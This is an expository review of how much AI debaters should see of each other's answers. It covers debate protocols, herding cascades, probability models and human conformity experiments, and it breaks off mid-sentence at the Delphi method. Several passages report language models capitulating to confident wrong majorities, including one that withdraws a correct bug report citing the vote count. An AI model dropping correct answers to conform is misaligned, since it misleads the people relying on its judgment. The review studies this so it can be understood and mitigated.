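# How much AI debaters should see of each other's answers across rounds

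## What debaters can be shown of each other's answers

In AI debate, two or more language models work on the same question and respond to one another's answers. Qian (2026) notes in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* that some people set up these debates to get a better answer than one model would give alone, while others want help supervising a model whose work they could not check unaided. For either purpose, someone must decide what each model can read of the others' work, and when. This decision matters because a model can correct its own mistake after reading a good argument, but may also drop a right answer after reading two confident wrong ones.

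In a *consensus debate*, which papers often call multi-agent debate, several models answer, read each other's answers and revise, and a majority vote decides the final answer. The vote helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models gets a quarter of all problems wrong. If their errors fall on different problems, two right answers always outvote the wrong one. If all three fail on the same problems, the vote is wrong as often as a single model. Disagreement also helps identify answers that are more likely to be wrong. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge independently whether pieces of code were correct. The majority was right on 65.3 percent of the pieces that split the panel four to three, and on 85.5 percent of the rest. After the models shared their answers for one round, nearly all of that disagreement disappeared.

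In a *judged debate*, models argue before a separate, usually weaker, judge that decides the outcome. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) classes it as a way to help a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model. In the recent version in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a proposer writes a program, a critic takes a position on whether it works, and a judge decides. This setup doesn't require the debaters to make different errors or to reach agreement. The judge needs someone to point out flaws, so a critic that wrongly accepts a faulty program gives the judge little help.

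### The standard recipe for consensus debate

Most consensus debates are based on the following procedure, which Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*.

1. Each model receives the question and answers it alone, with its reasoning.
2. A program copies every model's response into the prompts of the others, under a line such as "These are the solutions to the problem from other agents".
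3. Each model reads these responses and writes an updated answer.
4. After a fixed number of such rounds, the majority answer becomes the answer of the group.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the revision step as a formula:

$$g_i^{t} \sim l_i\big(P(q,\ \{g_j^{t-1}\}_{j \neq i},\ g_i^{t-1})\big)$$

Here $g_i^t$ is the whole response of debater $i$ in round $t$, $l_i$ is the model that produces it, $P$ is the prompt and $q$ is the question. The set in braces contains the other debaters' responses from the previous round, and the last term is the debater's own. A designer can cut the other debaters' responses down to just their answers or leave them out, and can keep or remove the last term.

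Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of an early ChatGPT model and two rounds. On arithmetic problems, debate reached 81.8 percent accuracy, compared with 69.0 percent for a majority vote without debate and 67.0 percent for one model alone. On grade-school math problems, the corresponding figures were 85, 81 and 77 percent. One of their examples asks for the number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One model answered 225, and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the correct solution, the first model adopted the right number of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It didn't reach 595 until the following round.

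Du and colleagues also found that their models were "agreeable". Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Some debates ended with the models confidently agreeing on a wrong answer.

*Full sharing* means showing debaters each other's whole answers, including both the conclusion and the reasoning. In practice, debaters often see slightly less than this. Shu passed on at most 400 characters of each peer's reasoning, and Wynn and colleagues had a model summarize the responses when they grew too long for the prompt.

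### The designer's choices

In a *blind first round*, each debater answers without seeing any other debater's output. This prevents communication but does not make errors statistically independent, since five copies of one model can still share a misconception. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction. After that round, debaters can write *simultaneously*, without seeing what the others are writing in the current round, or *sequentially*, each reading the earlier turns first. *When Order Matters* (2026) describes a fully sequential debate among three models, in which the second speaker reads the first and the third reads both, so only the first answers blind. A debate can also combine simultaneous and sequential turns. In the logic puzzles in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), every model first proposed a complete solution independently,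 and the models then took turns arguing about one part of the puzzle at a time.

The designer also chooses what to pass between debaters. One option is to pass on nothing and ask the debater to reconsider. This *second look*, which some papers call self-reflection, serves mainly as a control condition. *Answer-only sharing* passes on a peer's conclusion without its reasoning. Hao and colleagues tested both alongside full sharing, using prompts that differed only in their content. The second-look prompt contained the debater's own previous answer, the answer-only prompt added a list of the peers' answers, and the full-sharing prompt also included the peers' reasoning.

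*Partial disclosure*, meaning any rule that passes on some of a debater's output and withholds the rest, can take many forms between a bare answer and full sharing. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, challenged models with a rival's full reasoning, the same reasoning with half of its sentences deleted, the bare answer, or a short critique. Another model wrote the critique by finding the first point where the two arguments diverged and describing it in a brief remark. Qian's debaters saw each other's initial answers, but in later turns they saw only each other's replies, not their current choices or statements of position. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each model makes a public recommendation and shares at most one of its findings per round, and a separate request collects its private answer. This lets an experimenter track facts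 and opinions separately. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) proposes hiding responses from the previous round that are probably wrong, which requires some way to guess which ones those are.

Finally, the designer decides whether a debater knows who wrote each answer. Standard prompts label each response as the model's own or a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels. Among cases where two debaters had disagreed, they measured how often a debater then gave its peer's previous answer (*conformity*) and how often it repeated its own (*obstinacy*). With identical models and no labels, the two rates should be equal on average. On a broad multiple-choice exam, one 32-billion-parameter model's conformity exceeded its obstinacy by 0.608 with the labels and by 0.024 without them. In most of their tests, the labels pushed models toward the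 peer's answer, though in a few a model favored its own.

### An invented example

For example, three debaters might be asked what a $100 coat costs after a shop raises the price by 20 percent and then takes 20 percent off. Debaters A and B answer $100 because they assume that an equal rise and cut cancel. Debater C correctly answers $96, because the rise brings the price to $120 and 20 percent of $120 is $24. The table shows what each side would read from the other under five rules.

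| What the designer passes on | What C, who is right, reads | What A and B, who are wrong, read from C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No peer output | No peer output |
| Answer only | "$100" and "$100" | "$96" |
| Critique | "You forgot that the two changes cancel" | "The second 20 percent applies to $120, not to $100" |
| Reasoning without the answer | "An equal rise and cut cancel" | "The price rises to $120, and the cut takes a fifth of that" |
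| Everything | "They cancel, so $100", twice | The whole calculation, ending in $96 |

Under answer-only sharing, C sees that both other debaters answered $100. It can recheck its sum and keep its answer of $96, in which case the group still votes two to one for the wrong price, but the split remains visible. Or it can switch to $100 on the assumption that two debaters are more likely to be right than one, and then all three agree on the wrong price. A and B see C's answer but not how C reached it. One of them might redo the sum, but each also sees that the other gave the same answer it did.

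Full sharing lets A and B follow C's calculation and find the exact step where they went wrong, so the group can move to $96 for a good reason. It also shows C two fluent explanations that repeat the same mistake. Together they are hardly more evidence than one would be, but C may take them for two confirmations and give in.

The fourth row shows that withholding conclusions has limited effect, because the reasons often reveal the answer. Anyone who reads that the cut takes a fifth of $120 can finish the calculation. The critique in the third row is short and identifies the error, but only a debater who has understood the problem can write one like it. The critique that C receives is just as short, but it is wrong.

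### Flips, anchors and the difference between persuading and informing

A *flip* is a change in a debater's answer from one round to the next. A flip alone is weak evidence of peer influence, because models often change their answers when asked again. When Hao and colleagues asked copies of GPT-4o to reconsider questions on which the copies had disagreed, 37 percent of the answers changed even though the copies saw no peer output. A study will overstate peer influence if it attributes every flip after an exchange to that exchange.

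*Capitulation* means dropping one's answer for a peer's without finding an error in one's own reasoning. Shu describes a model that correctly caught a bug and then withdrew its objection, citing the vote count rather than the code: "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

Conformity is rarely so open, and from the outside it can look the same as a change of mind after real reflection. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, therefore examined the models' internal activity. They asked questions with an unspoken middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and had scripted peers agree on a wrong answer, such as Rome. When a model gave in, they could often still detect the original middle step, Spain, in its internal activity as it began to state the peers' answer. The trace was strong in one model, modest in two,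 and almost absent in a fourth until they hid that model's own earlier answer. Ni and Zou stress that such a trace does not prove a belief, but it suggests that a unanimous group may agree less than its answers indicate.

*Anchoring* is the influence of an answer a debater has already seen or given on its next answer. The anchor can come from a peer, as in the debates described by *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), where an early, often-repeated argument becomes the frame for everything after it, whether or not it is accurate. A debater's own earlier answer can also be the anchor. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, gave it advice from a fictitious second model in most conditions, and asked for a final choice.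 The model changed its mind in 13.1 percent of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5 percent when it could not. Ni and Zou found a far larger difference in one small model, which gave in to unanimous wrong peers on 8 percent of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89 percent when it could not. The two influences can therefore oppose each other. Hiding a debater's first answer may help it correct an old mistake, but it also removes something that helps it resist its peers.

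*Beneficial adoption* occurs when a debater switches from a wrong answer to a peer's right one, and *harmful adoption* when it switches from a right answer to a peer's wrong one. Hao and colleagues count moves from one wrong answer to another separately. Harmful adoption overlaps with capitulation but differs from it, because a debater can give in for no good reason and still reach the right answer, or carefully study a clever false argument and end up wrong.

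*Wrong unanimity* means that all debaters give the same wrong answer, so no disagreement signals a possible error. The number of *effective independent voters* is how many fully independent voters would produce a majority vote as accurate as that of the actual, correlated group. Seven debaters who share most of their mistakes may be equivalent to only two or three independent voters.

*Persuasion* is how far a message moves its reader toward the sender's answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Informativeness* is how far it moves the reader toward the correct answer. Kim and Khashabi's design makes the difference measurable. They paired each model's first answer with a conflicting one from another model, so that the first answer was right in about half the cases and the challenger was right in the others. They then recorded separately how often the model adopted the challenge when it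 had been right, a harmful adoption rate $h$, and when it had been wrong, a beneficial adoption rate $b$. If a share $c$ of first answers is right, and the only changes are adoptions of this kind, accuracy changes by

$$(1-c)\,b - c\,h.$$

The argument that persuades the most readers may not be the one that most improves accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of the first answers are right. A long, confident argument leads 80 percent of the readers who were wrong to switch to the right answer, but it also leads 70 percent of those who were right to switch to a wrong one. It persuades 75 percent of all readers and raises accuracy by 5 percentage points. A short critique corrects 40 percent of the wrong readers and misleads 10 percent of the right ones. It persuades only 25 percent of all readers but raises accuracy by 15 points. An observer who counted changed answers, or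 measured how quickly the group came to agree, would prefer the long argument.

A message can correct a debater's mistake only if it can change the debater's mind, so withholding everything does not solve the problem. Designers need to know which disclosures inform debaters more than they merely persuade them.

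## What probability theory says about sharing answers and sharing reasons

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each debater working alone picks the right one 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three of a group of three are right in 34.3 percent of cases (0.7³) and exactly two are right in 44.1 percent (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so a majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time. With seven debaters, the majority is right 87.4 percent of the time, and with fifteen, 95.0 percent.

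Under the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem, a majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows, provided that voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites the theorem as the basis for majority voting among language models, and notes that the guarantee fails when errors are not independent. It also fails when voters are right less than half the time. If three independent voters are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time. The requirement is weaker on questions with more than two options. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough group will almost always choose the right answer if each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single answer. For example, a 30 percent chance of choosing the right answer is enough if no wrong answer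 has more than a 25 percent chance.

### What correlated errors cost

Write 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If each debater is right with probability $p$, each result has variance $v = p(1-p)$. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two debaters' results. The share of right answers among three debaters then has variance

$$\frac{3v + 6rv}{9} = \frac{v(1+2r)}{3}.$$

For $n$ independent voters, the same variance is $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective independent voters:

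$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2r}.$$

Three debaters are worth three voters with no correlation, 1.5 at $r = 0.5$, and one at $r = 1$. For $N$ debaters the formula becomes $N/(1+(N-1)r)$, which never exceeds $1/r$. A hundred debaters with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth less than two independent ones. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses a measure with the same end points to track debaters from round to round.

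The formula matches the spread of the vote share, so it is only a guide to the accuracy of the vote. Suppose three debaters share one answer half the time and answer independently the rest of the time. Their correlation is 0.5, and their majority is right 74.2 percent of the time, midway between the accuracy of one debater and that of three independent debaters.

Debaters' answers can become highly correlated after an exchange without the group becoming less accurate. Suppose three independent debaters answer blind, read each other's answers, and all adopt the majority's. Each debater's accuracy rises from 70 to 78.4 percent, and the group's final answer is the same as a vote would have given. But agreement no longer helps identify doubtful cases. Before the exchange, the debaters were unanimous in 37 percent of cases and were right in 92.7 percent of those, while a two-to-one majority was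 right only 70 percent of the time. After the exchange they are always unanimous, and the share of cases in which they are unanimous and wrong rises from 2.7 to 21.6 percent. A designer who has kept the blind answers can still use them to tell the safe cases from the doubtful ones.

### When debaters answer in turn

Sequential turns can do more damage, because a debater who reads earlier answers may never reveal what it knew. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with a hundred people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks A is slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine people then receive private signals that favor B, but the one person whose signal favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's signal from that choice. It cancels out her own, so she falls back on the initial preference and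 also picks A. She would have picked A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. All hundred end up at A, although their combined evidence overwhelmingly favors B.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade, in which each person rationally follows the earlier choices regardless of their own information. Suppose that debaters answer one after another, see only earlier answers, and each have a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. They have no initial preference, and a debater whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal.

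Debater 1 answers according to its signal. Debater 2 does the same, since a conflicting signal would only balance the evidence. If both give the same answer, debater 3 should join them even when its own signal disagrees, because two signals outweigh one. Its answer then reveals nothing about its signal, so debater 4 is in the same position, and so is everyone after it. If debaters 1 and 2 disagree, their answers cancel and debater 3 is in the position debater 1 was in. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) gives the general rule that agents use their own signals until one answer leads by two, and then all follow that answer.

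Any such pair of signals is right on both counts with probability 0.49, wrong on both with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. Split pairs only postpone the outcome, so the probability that the cascade is wrong is

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.49} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 0.155,$$

or about 16 percent. After ten debaters a cascade has begun in nearly 99 percent of cases, and later debaters add nothing. The table compares the resulting vote with one that uses every signal, either because the debaters answer blind or because they pass on their signals as well as their answers.

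| Number of debaters | Vote is right if every signal counts | Vote is right if debaters see only earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 83.4% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 84.5% |

With three debaters, the cascade does not make the vote less accurate, because the third debater can only join a majority that the first two have already formed. In larger groups, the loss of accuracy grows quickly. Even the vote of an endless line of debaters is only slightly more accurate than that of five independent voters, whose majority would be right 83.7 percent of the time.

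These figures are also close to a best case. Banerjee chose his tie-breaking rules to minimize herding. Bikhchandani and colleagues let people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25 percent, because debater 2's agreement no longer shows that its signal matched debater 1's. If debater 2 always defers in a tie, everyone copies debater 1 and the group is wrong 30 percent of the time.

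Suppose that the first two signals are wrong and all later ones are right. If the debaters see only answers, they all answer wrongly. If they see signals, debater 3 still answers wrongly, because the evidence is two to one against the truth, but later debaters can see its correct signal. Debater 4 finds the evidence balanced and follows its own signal, which is right. Debater 5 sees a majority of signals for the right answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the same comparison and find that sharing answers and sharing signals give identical results until a cascade begins. After that, opposing signals can change the group's answer only if later people can see them.

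In this setting, for any group larger than three or four, showing debaters each other's answers but not their reasons does worse than either showing them everything or showing them nothing and taking a vote. The damage comes from combining answer-only sharing with sequential turns. In a blind first round, each answer reveals its author's signal, so showing only the answers afterwards loses no information. Banerjee derives a related result that people who don't yet know their places in line may all agree to prevent the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

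Even after a blind first round, debaters need to share more than their answers when some have better evidence than others. Suppose one debater has a signal that is right 95 percent of the time, and two others, who both disagree with it, have signals that are right 60 percent of the time. The first debater's evidence gives odds of 19 to 1 in its favor, and each opposing signal divides those odds by 1.5. The resulting odds are about 8.4 to 1, so the first debater has an 89 percent chance of being right but loses the vote. The other two need to see its reasons, or a reliable measure of its confidence, to know that they should switch to its answer.

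Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasize. In the example above, a cascade depends on a lead of two signals, no matter how many debaters have joined it. If everyone sees one more signal that points the other way, the lead falls to one and debaters start using their own signals again. Showing all the debaters one checkable fact can therefore reopen a question on which a large group has agreed.

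### Three models of consensus debate

Debaters in a consensus debate usually answer simultaneously, not one after another as people do in Banerjee's model, but they can still influence one another from round to round. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) applies the economists' theory to language models and points out that peer influence alone isn't enough to cause a cascade. The agents' choices must also feed back into what later agents see, as they do when debaters see each round's answers before the next round.

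#### Choi and colleagues: no gain on average

Suppose two debaters disagree and one of them is right. If each is equally likely to adopt the other's answer, the exchange is as likely to lose the right answer as to spread it, so the expected number of right debaters stays at one. Choi and colleagues extend this idea to larger groups and several rounds. They prove that a debater's belief in the right answer is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which rises and falls but doesn't change on average.

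In their model, a debater assigns a weight to each possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Every answer it reads, including its own, then adds one to the weight of that option. If the right answer has weight $a$ out of a total of $s$, and $k$ of the $n$ answers that the debater reads are right, its new belief is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{a+k}{s+n}.$$

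When each of those answers is right with probability $a/s$, the expected value of $k$ is $na/s$, and the expected new belief is still $a/s$. The table shows this for three identical debaters who start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 10/13 = 76.9% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
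| 1 | 18.9% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 7/13 = 53.8% |

The average of the last column, weighted by probability, is exactly 70 percent, but the vote becomes slightly less accurate. All three debaters have read the same answers, so an unlucky first round makes them all more likely to be wrong, and a vote on their next answers is right 78.0 percent of the time instead of 78.4. If the debaters are more impressionable and start with weights of only 0.7 and 0.3, the vote's accuracy falls to 74.5 percent, although the average debater is still right 70 percent of the time. In this case the correlation between their answers rises from zero to about 0.19, which leaves 2.2 effective independent voters.

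The proof requires each debater's belief to equal the average belief of the debaters it reads. This holds for identical debaters who all read one another, but it can fail when they read different peers. The model also doesn't represent reasoning. An answer with a careful proof and a bare guess each add one to the count, so full sharing and answer-only sharing have the same effect in the model.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction with five debaters on seven benchmarks and describe the average accuracy across rounds as essentially flat. With one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less between the first and fifth rounds of debate on four benchmarks, but it fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent on formal logic and from 77.4 to 72.9 percent on grade-school math. These averages leave out any change that occurred when the debaters first read each other's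 answers, before the first round was scored. On arithmetic, the model was right 81.4 percent of the time working alone, but its copies averaged 54.0 percent in the first round of debate. On some tasks, then, the real debates did worse than the neutral model predicts.

#### Hu and colleagues: a good argument can spread

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach a more favorable conclusion. They assume that every question has a correct underlying interpretation, or "concept", and that debaters use each other's responses as evidence about which concept is correct. For a concept $\theta$, a question $x$ and responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$, a debater's updated belief is

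$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

Each response counts in proportion to how likely it would be if the concept were correct. Suppose the price of the $100 coat again rises by 20 percent and then falls by 20 percent, and a reader initially gives equal weight to two interpretations, that the changes cancel and that the second percentage applies to the new price. The full calculation ending in $96 is ten times as likely to come from someone with the correct interpretation, and each claim that the changes cancel is twice as likely to come from someone with the wrong one. After reading one correct calculation and two mistaken claims, the reader has odds of 10 to 4 in favor of the correct interpretation, or 71 percent. If the reader saw only the answer "$96" instead of the calculation, and that answer were only twice as likely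 under the correct interpretation, the odds would be 2 to 4, or 33 percent, so in this model seeing the reasons can change which interpretation the reader favors.

Hu and colleagues prove that a response raises expected accuracy in the next round if it is more likely under the true concept than under any other. They also prove that debate is more accurate than a vote on the initial answers if at least one debater starts with such a response. They assume that every debater finds the question more probable under the true concept, and that responses are independent once the concept is fixed.

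Neither proof fully establishes its theorem. Adding one good response to a fixed set of others does help, but the proof doesn't show that one good response outweighs several misleading ones. The comparison with voting has a larger gap, because its proof treats the initial vote as about as accurate as the average debater, with a difference that becomes negligible in large groups. For independent voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, the vote is more accurate than the average voter by 17.4 percentage points with seven voters and 25 points with fifteen, and the difference keeps growing toward 30. The proof therefore supports the claim that debate can make the average debater more accurate, but not the claim that debate beats a vote.

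In their experiments with seven debaters and up to ten rounds, debate was more accurate than voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, equally accurate in one and less accurate in six. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six benchmarks, rising, for example, from 77.8 to 81.8 percent on a test of judging whether responses follow instructions. A smaller Llama model fell from 81.8 to 74.0 percent on a test of judging whether statements about sports were plausible. Many of the differences were smaller than the margins of error.

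#### Estornell and Liu: a shared mistake can spread too

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) had earlier used the same updating formula to explain how debate goes wrong. It separates the formula into what a model would have answered alone and a "skew" caused by the other responses. The skew is a product, so it grows very fast with repetition. If two more debaters claim that the changes to the coat's price cancel, the four claims together count 16 to 1 for the wrong interpretation and outweigh the correct calculation's 10 to 1.

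Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, the concept behind them comes to determine the next answer, outweighing the other responses and even the question. They also prove that as the number of copies of one model grows, the probability that a round changes the group's most likely concept approaches zero, so debate only confirms what the group already favored.

This is especially harmful when the models share a misconception, which Estornell and Liu define as a wrong concept that, to a model, seems to explain most questions of some kind better than the true concept. The more debaters share it, the lower the group's expected final accuracy. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding models would help, because models trained on similar data are likely to have the same misconception. In the coat example, four claims from such models are one piece of evidence, worth 2 to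 1, but multiplying them as if they were independent gives 16 to 1.

### Which assumption makes the difference

Estornell and Liu use the same formula as Hu and colleagues, so their disagreement is about how debaters interpret questions. Hu and colleagues assume that the question alone leads every debater toward the correct interpretation. Estornell and Liu describe the opposite case, a misconception, in which most questions of the same kind lead the debater toward a wrong interpretation.

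Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compare the two theories and distinguish a neutral regime from a corrective one. They argue that debate becomes corrective when there is an asymmetry in favor of the truth, most simply when at least one debater starts out right. But a right answer isn't enough by itself. Choi and colleagues' debates often contain one, and expected accuracy still doesn't rise, because a right answer carries no more weight than a wrong one. The corrective result depends on the assumption that debaters can tell, at least a little better than chance, which messages are right.

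For example, a debater might start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, then read one answer that has a 70 percent chance of being right. If right and wrong answers both add one to their weights, the debater's expected belief in the right answer stays at 70 percent. If right answers add two because they come with convincing reasons, while wrong answers still add one, the expected belief rises to 71.6 percent.

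Several extensions of Choi and colleagues' model add an advantage of this kind. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights answers by each debater's confidence and proves that expected accuracy rises if confidence is positively correlated with correctness. Starting with more diverse answers makes it more likely that the right one is present, but the debate itself remains neutral. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each debater's private critique of what it has read, which raises expected accuracy if the critique tends toward the truth. *When Identity Skews Debate*, the study by Choi, Zhu and Li that removed name labels, instead weights answers by who wrote them.

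Choi and colleagues also tested an extreme version in which a debater that reached the right answer could never leave it. This raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50 to 68 percent. The rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how much accuracy was lost when debaters gave up right answers. Some models may already have part of the needed asymmetry between right and wrong answers. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that under one protocol a small Qwen2.5 model gained little over voting, while a newer Qwen3 model of similar size gained in every round.

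### What the models leave out

The case for sharing reasons treats written arguments like private signals, which makes the arguments look more reliable than they are. Banerjee's diners know how reliable their signals are, and when the signals are shared, everyone sees them unaltered. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that talking leads people toward the right choice if communication is "credible and costless". Language models can easily produce an argument for almost any answer, but that doesn't make the argument credible.

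A reader may also treat fluent writing as evidence. If the wrong answers in the calculation above come with the more impressive explanations and add two, while the right answers add one, the debater's expected belief falls from 70 to 68.4 percent. Sharing reasons has the same power as before, but it now moves the debater away from the right answer. A designer cannot determine from the theorems which case applies to a given model, because that depends on how the model responds to good and bad arguments.

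The independence assumption also becomes less plausible after the first exchange. A debater's second answer depends partly on the answers it has just read, so a reader who counts it as new evidence counts those answers twice. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that independence may fail if debaters copy or refer to one another, but they consider the assumption reasonable when debaters respond in parallel. After the first round, though, debaters who respond in parallel have all read the same text.

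False reasons can do a kind of harm that none of these models represents. A wrong signal in a cascade adds misleading evidence but leaves the next person's own signal intact. A debater that accepts the claim that an equal percentage rise and cut cancel out may redo the sum using that rule, and so corrupt the calculation that could have exposed the mistake. But a debater that finds the flaw in a stated reason can reject every copy of it at once.

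## What experiments on human groups found about independent first answers

The advice to let debaters answer alone before they share anything comes from experiments on people. The experiments compared people who learned what others thought with people who did not, so they can separate the effect of learning others' views from the effect of thinking again.

### Asch's wrong majorities

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated a student among six to eight others and asked each of them to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working with Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. The 123 students tested gave the majority's wrong answer on 36.8 percent of those trials.

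The task itself was easy. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, had 37 other students write down their answers without knowing anyone else's, and 35 made no mistakes. About a quarter of the students facing the majority never gave in, while another quarter gave in on at least eight of the 12 trials.

In interviews afterwards, some students said they had concluded that the group must be right. Others suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but still went along. The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard, who studied the same kind of pressure, distinguished *informational* influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from *normative* influence, in which they try to meet others' expectations, for example to avoid ridicule. They predicted that normative influence would weaken if nobody could tell who had given which answer, or if people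 felt bound by a judgment they had already made. Asking people to write down their first answers privately can create both conditions.

Asch also varied the size of the majority. Students made errors on 3.6 percent of trials against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three. Larger majorities made little further difference to the error rate, which was 31.2 percent against fifteen.

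Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. Students with one partner who answered truthfully made a quarter as many errors. Even a dissenter who chose a line further from the correct length than the majority's choice reduced the error rate to 9 percent. But when a truthful partner joined the majority after six trials, students gave in about as often as if they had never had a partner. Their errors rose less if the partner left the room. A debater who switches to the majority's answer early could similarly make any other debater who still disagrees more likely to give in.

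### Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune

A majority's answer is at least plausible evidence, but Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, found that even a random number can influence an estimate. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received a 10, and 45 in the group that received a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

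People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 512 when the list began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8. Students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. Hiding others' answers in the first round does not prevent this kind of anchoring.

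### Lorenz and colleagues: more agreement without more accuracy

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, divided 144 students in Zurich into sessions of 12 and asked each session six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and could not talk. They estimated each quantity over five rounds and rated their confidence after the first and last. They earned money for estimates within 40 percent of the truth, and more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with each other.

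Each session answered two questions under each of three conditions:

- **No information:** students saw only their own previous estimate, as in a second look.
- **Average only:** they also saw the average of all 12 estimates from the previous round.
- **Full information:** they saw everyone's estimates from all previous rounds.

The "full" condition included no reasoning, so it was much narrower than full sharing in an AI debate. Both social conditions were forms of answer-only sharing.

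A few very high guesses distorted the ordinary average. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometer, but the students' first estimates averaged 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured each group's accuracy by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and gives extreme guesses less weight. The geometric mean of the population density estimates was 132.

When students saw each other's estimates, the diversity of those estimates fell sharply, but the group's error fell only slightly, and not significantly. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this slight improvement, seen especially in the average-only condition, to the particular questions asked. The geometric mean of the guesses was usually somewhat too low, while the ordinary average that students saw was much too high, so seeing it happened to move their guesses in the right direction.

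Sharing also left the right answer nearer the edge of the group's 12 estimates. When the estimates were ranked, a range around the middle had to include about one more estimate on each side to contain the right answer. This effect was stronger when students saw only the average than when they saw every estimate. Students in both social conditions gained more confidence than those in the control condition, although their groups had not become significantly more accurate.

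An invented example shows how these effects can occur together. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 90, 130 and 170, which average 130. If each moves halfway toward that average, their new estimates are 110, 130 and 150. The average is still 130, but their range no longer includes 100, and because the estimates are closer together, they look like more reliable evidence for an answer near 130.

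At the same time, the typical person has become more accurate. If errors are squared, the following equation always holds:

$$\text{average individual error} = \text{error of the group average} + \text{diversity}.$$

Here diversity is the average squared distance from the group's average. In the example, the first round gives 1,967 = 900 + 1,067 and the second gives 1,167 = 900 + 267, so individual error falls only because diversity falls. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, use this equation to answer a critic who pointed out that information exchange improved the students' individual estimates. They accept the improvement, but warn that an outside decision maker may see a range of confident opinions and wrongly assume that the truth lies within it. The same exchange could therefore help a designer who uses one debater's final answer, but not one who combines all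 the answers.

Even the first estimates may not have been completely free of influence. They seemed more diverse in the control condition, and Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students who expected others to see their estimates may have avoided extreme ones.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is an early procedure for controlling what members of a group learn about each other's answers, and when. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an experiment with it in 1963. A typical version works as follows:

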